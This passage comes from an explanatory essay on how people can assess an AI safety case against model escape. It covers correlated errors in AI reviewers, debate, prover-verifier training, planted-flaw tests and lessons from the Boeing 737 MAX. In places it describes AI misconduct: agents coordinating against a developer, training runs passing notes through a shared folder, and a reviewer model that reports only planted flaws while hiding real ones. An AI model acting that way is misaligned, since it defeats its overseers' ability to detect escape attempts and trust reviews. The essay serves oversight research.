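chance that both miss a flaw = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

With m at 10%, a correlation of 0 gives 1%, and a correlation of 0.44 gives 5%.

Real correlations can be higher than that. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers to each of 400 questions. The models were 91–93% accurate, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. At that correlation, two reviewers that each miss 10% of the 200 flaws would both miss about 12 of them.

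Adding many more AI reviewers doesn't solve the problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges were all wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The nine were statistically equivalent to about two independent judges. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) reports that more than 80 AI agents unanimously agreed that a nonexistent security flaw was real.

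Using a second AI reviewer from another company may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models from the same developer share more errors, but Hossain and colleagues found almost the same error correlation between frontier models from different companies as between Google's own. The correlation was much lower, about 0.07, between a frontier model and a small open-weight model (one that anybody can download). The small models were wrong about a third of the time, but one of them might still be the better second reviewer.

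Suppose two such models each judge whether 200 claims are sound, and people examine every claim on which they disagree. The measured accuracies and correlations imply roughly these results:

| Pair of reviewers | Claims that both get wrong | Claims that people have to examine |
|---|---|---|
| Two frontier models | 10 | 13 |
| A frontier model and a small open-weight one | 7 | 70 |

The weaker reviewer adds some independence and reduces the number of hidden mistakes, but it gives people five times as much to read. Human reviewers also make some of the same mistakes as each other, as Knight and Leveson's student programmers did, so a developer should measure the overlap for people as well.

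### Explanations and trust

If an AI reviewer tells the manager that the escape tests are adequate and gives fluent reasons, those reasons may help the manager judge the tests, or they may only make the manager more willing to agree. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was right.

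Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found a more hopeful result in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). They asked people to solve mazes with help from an AI system that was sometimes wrong. When the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer easy to check, people followed fewer wrong answers. The manager would need days to check the three reasons for trusting the escape tests, but only ten minutes to check the claim "Run 8,112 reads a note that run 7,940 left in the shared folder." The manager could check that claim without trusting the AI.

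AI reviewers are better used to find faults than to give reassurance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites experiments in which AI-written criticism helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the AI critics also invented some problems. An invented problem usually wastes the reader's time, while false reassurance can hide a danger.

A more capable AI adviser isn't necessarily safer. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which an AI adviser argued to AI judges for a single answer, which was correct half the time. With stronger advisers, the judges agreed more often and were less accurate.

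### Debate

One remedy is to give the adviser an opponent, as Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker AI system decides which is right. Irving and his coauthors hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie, which would make honesty the best strategy.

Suppose one AI system says that 12 of the developer's 200,000 transcripts contain an escape attempt, and another says 13. A judge can settle the matter like this:

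1. Each system divides its total between the first 100,000 transcripts and the last 100,000.
2. Since the totals differ, the figures for at least one half must differ too. The systems continue with that half and divide it again.
3. After at most 18 divisions, they disagree about a single transcript. The judge reads it.

The judge reads for five minutes instead of 16,700 hours. In the paper's mathematical model, a judge with limited computing time who hears only one adviser can settle problems whose solutions are quick to check, such as a sudoku. If the judge instead hears two debaters who play perfectly, it can settle what computer scientists believe is a much larger class of problems, including who should win certain board games.

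The result depends on several assumptions:

- **The honest system knows the answer.** If neither system noticed the escape attempts, they won't disagree about them.
- **The two systems really compete.** *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) lists this as an assumption of simple debate, and the agents that cooperated against Hugging Face are a reason to doubt it.
- **The judge can settle the last step.** Someone who doesn't recognise an escape attempt will learn nothing by reading the final transcript.
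- **The question divides cleanly.** Runs that communicate through shared notes don't, because the judge has to read them together.

In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a further difficulty, in which a dishonest debater can make an argument so long that the honest debater can't find the mistake, even though it knows there is one. If one of 400 claims is false and the honest debater has to guess which, it will be right one time in 400. Researchers have since proposed more elaborate rules to reduce this problem.

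People can divide a large question into parts small enough to check. In 2021, Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to summarise short passages of a book, then summarise the summaries, until one summary covered the whole book. People could judge each step without reading the entire book, but only about 5% of the finished summaries were as good as human ones. A safety case summarised this way could lose a connection between distant passages, such as the fact that two barriers use the same password.

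### Experiments with human judges

Early experiments with debate gave mixed results. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recount in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that short debates did not help people answer questions about a long text in 2022. In 2023, debate worked better than a single adviser when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see.

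Two later studies asked people to judge factual claims before and after hearing from AI systems. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) used claims about COVID-19. Carro and colleagues used claims about unfamiliar technologies, such as supersonic aircraft, and recruited 507 people across all their experiments. They drew about half of their judges from people who already held a false belief about the topic, so accuracy could start below 50%.

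| What the judges heard | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19: a debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19: one adviser who disagreed with the judge | 62.8% | 58.7% |
| Technology: a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Technology: one adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate helped in both studies, but a single adviser didn't. In the COVID-19 study, the single adviser also tended to make people more confident whether or not they were right. Even so, the technology judges' 57.6% accuracy is not much better than the 50% expected from guessing between two statements. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. A manager would want much higher accuracy before approving a training run.

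Replacing the human judge with an AI judge did not reliably help. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. These experiments used short debates on questions whose answers the researchers already knew. Nobody has shown that debate helps an assessor find errors in a real safety case.

### Training for answers that people can check

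In 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make a model's answers to school mathematics problems easier to check. They trained a strong model, the prover, to write solutions that a much weaker model, the verifier, would accept. Sometimes they rewarded the prover for correct solutions and sometimes for wrong ones that the verifier accepted. They then retrained the verifier on both kinds and repeated the process.

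As training went on, people with little time became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions but worse at judging the deliberately misleading ones. Training had made the helpful solutions clearer and the misleading ones more convincing, so the method's value in a safety case depends on which kind of prover wrote the solution. Training for checkable answers also produced only about half the gain in accuracy that training for correct answers alone did, a loss the researchers called a legibility tax.

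*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid the legibility tax by having one model solve the problem and a second, the translator, rewrite the solution in a form that is easier to check. The solver doesn't change, so it loses no accuracy. In experiments, the translated solutions were easier to check, but no proper study with human readers has been done yet. An assessor would also need to know that the translation was faithful, because a clear account of the grading code doesn't help if it describes different code.

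An answer that can be checked may still be checked incorrectly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that theories of this kind usually assume a reliable verifier, but that a person may misjudge even a prescribed check.

### Testing the reviewer

If an AI reviewer checks the grading code, somebody has to check the reviewer, and if another AI system does that, somebody has to check that system too. Planting flaws in a safety case offers a way out of this regress, because the person who plants a flaw knows it is there without trusting any reviewer.

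In 2024, Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained an AI critic to find bugs in computer code. Contractors inserted bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and the researchers used those bugs to train and test the critic. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and made fewer false reports.

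The developer could plant 200 flaws in copies of its safety case. If the AI reviewer found 180, the assessor could conclude that it finds between about 85% and 94% of flaws like those. The assessor could then give the same copies to a second reviewer and count how many of the 20 missed flaws it found, which would show whether 2 or 10 are likely to remain after both reviews. Hossain and colleagues similarly recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate how accurate AI judges are and which mistakes they share.

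Like the test with hidden transcripts, the test with planted flaws covers only the kinds of flaw that somebody thought of. Suppose the real case has 160 flaws of familiar kinds, of which the reviewer finds 90%, and 40 of kinds that nobody anticipated, of which it finds 30%. It will miss 16 of the familiar flaws and 28 of the others, for a total of 44. An assessor who applied the 90% rate from the planted test to all 200 flaws would have expected it to miss 20.

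Planted flaws may also be easier to find than real ones, because inserting them may leave visible traces. An assessor could reduce this problem by restoring old mistakes, such as an error from an earlier draft that was later corrected. But a model that can tell planted flaws from real ones might report the planted ones and withhold the real ones. This is a particular concern if the reviewer is a version of the model under review.

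A failed test can also be hard to interpret. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (2026) examines tests in which researchers edit the evidence and see whether an AI judge changes its verdict. If the verdict stays the same, the judge may have ignored the evidence, or it may not have been able to perceive the edit. So if a developer changes one line of a long transcript and the AI reviewer still passes the transcript, the assessor should ask the reviewer what that line says before concluding that it ignored the change.

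Comparing AI reviewers' judgments can sometimes show that a reviewer is unreliable, even when nobody knows the right answers. If two reviewers disagree about whether 40 of the 400 claims are sound, one must be wrong each time, so at least one of them has made 20 or more mistakes. An assessor who can accept only ten mistakes then knows that at least one reviewer isn't good enough. But if the reviewers agree about all 400 claims, they could both be right or both be wrong. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) explores this kind of reasoning and allows for shared errors.

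A good result on planted flaws could therefore be one of the stated grounds for warranted deference to an AI reviewer, but only for the kinds of flaw tested. Someone also has to understand the safety case well enough to plant flaws that matter. The developer could ask an AI system to write them, but a person would then have to confirm that each one was a real flaw and think of the kinds the AI had left out.

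## What is lost when no one understands the whole case

Suppose the developer has used every substitute for reading described so far. A proof checker has accepted the proof about the network filter, two graders have processed every transcript, people have read a random sample, and AI reviewers have tested all 400 claims. Every claim has some support, but nobody could explain how the claims together show that the model won't escape.

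Someone who understood the whole case could see how separately approved parts interact, notice when a proof is about the wrong property, predict what will happen in new conditions, know when to stop, and explain the decision afterwards. Some of these abilities are easier to replace than others. The best evidence comes from an airliner and from software with machine-checked proofs.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

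On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea shortly after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157. On both flights, false sensor readings caused a function called MCAS to push the nose down.

The US accident investigator describes the function in the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). The MAX's new engines tended to push its nose up when the wings met the air at a steep angle, so Boeing added software to push it down again:

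1. A sensor measures the angle at which the wings meet the air.
2. If the angle is too steep while the pilots are flying by hand with the flaps retracted, MCAS tilts the stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to lower the nose.
3. The pilots can stop or reverse this with switches on the control wheel.
4. If they do, and the sensor still shows a steep angle, MCAS acts again five seconds later.

On the Lion Air flight, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. Over the last six minutes or so, MCAS lowered the nose more than 20 times. The crew raised it again each time, but didn't fully counter the last few movements.

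The FAA then asked specialists from its own staff, NASA and nine other aviation authorities to examine how it had certified the flight controls. In the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), they reported that certification had produced "a large number of large documents", many of them revisions of documents for the previous 737. The description of MCAS was scattered among several documents. FAA engineers could have read everything Boeing submitted without learning key details, such as which signals MCAS used and how far it could move the stabiliser. Boeing sent the FAA a summary of its hazard analysis, but the details, including important assumptions, were in Boeing's internal documents. Nobody had assessed the safety of MCAS as a complete function.

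MCAS also changed during development. Boeing first designed it for high speeds, then extended it to low speeds, which made it much more aggressive:

| Version of the software requirements | What it covered | Boeing's safety assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Revision C | High speeds only | Covered this version |
| Revision D | Low speeds added during flight tests | Not updated |
| Revision E | The version on the certified aircraft | Not updated |

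Few people at the FAA were in a position to notice. Its office overseeing Boeing had 45 staff, 24 of them engineers, while about 1,500 people at Boeing did certification work on the FAA's behalf. The FAA at first kept the review of the MCAS safety documents for itself but later delegated it to Boeing. The Joint Authorities Technical Review team believed that FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

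This is evidence that a large set of documents can fail to inform its readers, but the documents were also incomplete and out of date, so better organisation alone might not have helped. PBS's *Regulators fault both Boeing, FAA in certifying 737 MAX* (2019) instead reports the findings as being that Boeing withheld key information and the FAA lacked the expertise to understand the system, which would call for disclosure and better staffing. All of these problems probably contributed. Even an honest developer can still hide a fact by accident if the relevant information is scattered across many documents.

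### How approved parts interact

The safety issues the FAA (2021) later identified included MCAS's use of a single sensor and its repeated commands. Neither is hard to understand. The danger was greater because a false reading from that sensor also set off other warnings. On both accident flights, the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and alerts appeared because the airspeed and altitude readings differed between the two sides of the cockpit.

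Boeing reused assumptions from earlier aircraft about how crews would respond to a faulty sensor. On those aircraft, the fault didn't activate MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that adding MCAS invalidated the assumptions under some conditions, and that Boeing hadn't adequately considered whether the other warnings would distract pilots from the moving stabiliser.

An AI system could look for such combinations by brute force. The developer's 400 claims form 79,800 pairs and about 10.6 million groups of three. If an AI reviewer examined every group of three and raised a false alarm on one in 1,000, people would need almost 900 hours to read the 10,600 or so false alarms at five minutes each.

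A person who understands the system has a shorter method, which is to pick one part, such as the sensor, and ask what depends on it. Software can do the same with recorded dependencies, and can check more of them than a person would have the patience for. It won't find a dependency that is missing from the records, such as the link between tests that share a folder.

### Proving the wrong property

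A proof might seem to make understanding unnecessary, at least for the part of the system it covers. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, tested how far this is true. They studied IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes that keep copies of the same data on several computers. Each had machine-checked proofs. After more than eight months of reading the code and testing it, the researchers had found 16 bugs:

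| Where the bugs were | Number | An example |
|---|---|---|
| The layer connecting the proved code to the network and disk | 11 | A server erased its old backup before safely saving the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| The specification | 2 | A check that could never fail |
| The verification tools | 3 | A tool reported success after the program searching for a proof had crashed |

Each proof showed that the program would meet its specification if the network, disk and tools behaved as assumed, so the proofs didn't rule out these bugs. Chapar's design assumed a reliable network, for instance, but its servers used a communication method that can lose or repeat messages. A repeated message could make a server overwrite new data with old. In Verdi, a function generated from proved code crashed when another computer fell more than 500,000 requests behind, because the proof didn't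 cover how much memory the function used.

IronFleet provides the clearest example of a proof that leaves out something important. If a customer sends a payment, gets no reply and sends it again, the server should pay only once. IronFleet contained code to ensure this, but researchers disabled it by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known the specification didn't cover repeated requests, and that their definition of correctness didn't require it to. But a bank that heard only that the software was "verified" could easily assume that the proof ruled out double payments.

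The tool failure had a more mundane cause, in the code that read the verifier's messages rather than the part that reasons about proofs. That code stopped at a report of no errors, before it reached the message that the proof search had crashed. It would then have approved any program, even one that asserted a falsehood.

Sound checking therefore depends on assumptions that someone has to examine, but they may not have to read much. Most of the bugs were in components of a few hundred lines, in systems of 20,000 to 54,000 lines. Some of the work can also be automated. Fonseca and colleagues built tools that detect 13 of the 16 bugs. They built the tools after finding the bugs, so the tools might do worse on new ones.

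One of the tools deliberately damages a program and checks whether it still passes verification. The developer could do the same with its network filter by deleting a rule and rerunning the proof checker. If the filter still passed, the specification would be too weak. This works only for protections that exist, so if IronFleet had never included code to handle repeated requests, the tool would have had nothing to delete.

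### Predicting behaviour in new conditions

Boeing tested how pilots would respond if MCAS activated by mistake. In a flight simulator, it moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, and pilots noticed the trim wheel turning, the control column getting heavier and the nose dropping. But according to the NTSB, the tests didn't simulate a faulty sensor, so the column didn't shake and no airspeed or altitude alerts appeared. Boeing said it wanted to study how pilots responded to the movement, regardless of its cause. It rated the hazard "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic".

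The simulator results may have been accurate for the conditions tested. Repeating the tests 1,000 times would have made the results more precise, but the tests would still have lacked the alarms. Someone who knew how a false reading reached both MCAS and the cockpit warnings could have predicted that pilots might have to deal with both at once. The developer's transcripts are limited in a similar way because they all come from a sealed environment.

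Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, recommend putting this kind of knowledge into causal models of the system and its environment, so that engineers could state more rigorously whether their safety requirements are complete and consistent. A causal model of the MAX would have arrows from the sensor to both MCAS and the alarms. A computer could trace these arrows, but someone would first have to know enough to draw them. Burton and colleagues expect some uncertainty to remain because AI systems and their environments are so complex, and they want people to keep revisiting the argument and be open about its weaknesses.

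An alternative is to limit the damage without predicting the behaviour. Rushby considers it impossible to assure the accuracy of the models of the world that machine learning builds, and describes guards and layers of defence that could provide assurance instead. On the MAX, the guard could have been a simple rule that switched MCAS off whenever the two sensors differed by 15 degrees or more. They differed by about 20 degrees on the Lion Air flight and 59 degrees on the Ethiopian flight, so the rule would have worked on both, even if nobody knew why a sensor had failed.

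Guards are probably the best substitute for prediction when the harm is easy to recognise. A developer can cut a network connection if it carries unexpected traffic. It is harder to write a rule that detects a model helping another model in a way nobody has imagined.

### Recognising when to stop

People can sometimes stop a danger they don't understand. On the flight before the Lion Air crash, a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same faulty readings. They noticed that the aircraft was lowering its own nose, and the captain cut the power to the stabiliser motor. When he switched it back on, the problem returned almost immediately, so he switched it off for good. The crew then adjusted the stabiliser by hand and landed safely.

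But the next crew was still in danger. The NTSB's account of what the captain told an engineer after landing lists the airspeed and altitude alerts and a warning light, but not the stabiliser. The aircraft crashed on its next flight.

Nine days after that crash, the FAA ordered changes to the flight manual that told crews what to do if the stabiliser moved by itself, and the fleet kept flying. The Ethiopian crew apparently did cut the power to the motor, but the aircraft was already so far out of balance that they had to keep pulling on the control column. The data suggest that the power was back on shortly before the crash, when MCAS acted for the last time. The FAA grounded the MAX in the United States three days later.

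Boeing had assumed that repeated MCAS activations were no worse than one, because the crew would rebalance the aircraft after each. The Lion Air flight recorder contained evidence against this assumption. Anyone who saw that evidence and knew the safety assessment depended on it had a strong reason to consider grounding the fleet. That is easier to say in hindsight. The Joint Authorities Technical Review team didn't examine decisions made after certification in depth, but it recommended that the FAA review how it analyses risk after a fatal accident.

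A developer can prepare for this by listing the assumptions behind its case and deciding in advance which observations would halt the run. For example, monitoring software could pause training whenever an agent contacts an unapproved server, at any hour and regardless of deadlines. But agents that left notes in a shared folder wouldn't trigger this rule, and somebody would have to recognise that the notes mattered.

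### Explaining the decision afterwards

Good records can replace much of what people would otherwise have to remember. The MAX investigators could tell which version of MCAS Boeing had analysed and which went into service, even though they hadn't worked on the aircraft.

The team couldn't settle other questions from the records. The MAX's autopilot doesn't disconnect when the column shakes to warn of a stall, and the team couldn't determine how Boeing had shown that the aircraft complied with the relevant rule. The team also heard that Boeing and the authorities had agreed to leave the aircraft safety assessment out of the certification plan, but the only record it found of this agreement was the authorities' acceptance of the plan.

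AI tools could make such records more complete by saving every version, result and approval. They could also write a fluent justification after a decision was made, but records can preserve only the reasons that people had at the time. If the manager approved the training run because the grading code's count was low, even a good essay about the quality of the code wouldn't give the reason for the approval.

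### Safe systems and mistaken experts

Commercial aviation, where nobody owns a single safety case for the whole system, is also the best evidence against requiring anyone to understand everything. In 2019 the five-year worldwide average was one fatal airliner crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, and US airlines had had one passenger fatality in more than ten years. Passengers were right to trust this system, even though presumably no individual understood all of it.

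Some of that safety came from decades of flying similar aircraft and learning from accidents, a record that a new AI model doesn't have. Still, some gaps in understanding are inevitable in any system, and the University of York's *3.2.2 Managing assurance deficits* asks engineers to make sure the known ones don't create an unacceptable risk.

People can also introduce errors because they think they understand a system. Boeing's engineers didn't regard MCAS as new, partly because a military tanker already used a version of it. They also judged that high speeds were the critical case, so they didn't update the safety assessment when they extended MCAS to low speeds. Both beliefs made some sense, and together they gave experienced engineers a reason not to reassess the system. A rule requiring a new assessment after every change, regardless of the engineers' judgment, would have forced them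 to do so.

The rule might not have been enough, because repeating an assessment helps much less if nobody questions the assumptions behind it. According to the NTSB, Boeing's pilots re-evaluated the hazard in a simulator after the company decided to extend MCAS to low speeds, and the rating stayed the same.

The software study is also evidence that machine checking can prevent mistakes that human understanding doesn't. Fonseca and colleagues looked for mistakes in the protocols, the notoriously difficult rules by which the computers agree on their data, and found none in the three verified systems. Four established but unverified systems had 12 confirmed protocol bugs in one year, although their programmers had presumably tried hard to understand the protocols.

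These counts aren't directly comparable, since the established systems were larger and had many more users. Jones (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, objected that a fair comparison would be with systems checked by other techniques for the same cost. The 12 bugs were also only about 2% of the 555 in the sample. About 70% of the 555 were in storage and management tools, most of which the verified prototypes didn't have. But for the protocols themselves, the proofs seem to have worked better than expertise.

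### What the substitutes leave uncovered

The substitutes are often faster and more consistent than people, and a developer should use them even if its staff understand the case well. All of them depend on what someone has already recorded, built or thought of:

| What understanding lets people do | Best substitute | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| See how approved parts interact | A record of what each claim depends on, which software can search | Dependencies that nobody recorded |
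| Notice that a proof concerns the wrong property | Damaging the system on purpose to see whether the proof fails | Protections that nobody built or specified |
| Predict behaviour in new conditions | Tests in those conditions, and guards that limit the harm | Conditions that nobody tested and harms that no guard recognises |
| Recognise when to stop | Automatic halts when an observation contradicts a listed assumption | Warning signs that don't match any rule |
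| Explain the decision afterwards | Dated records of versions, evidence, assumptions and reasons | Reasons that nobody had at the time |
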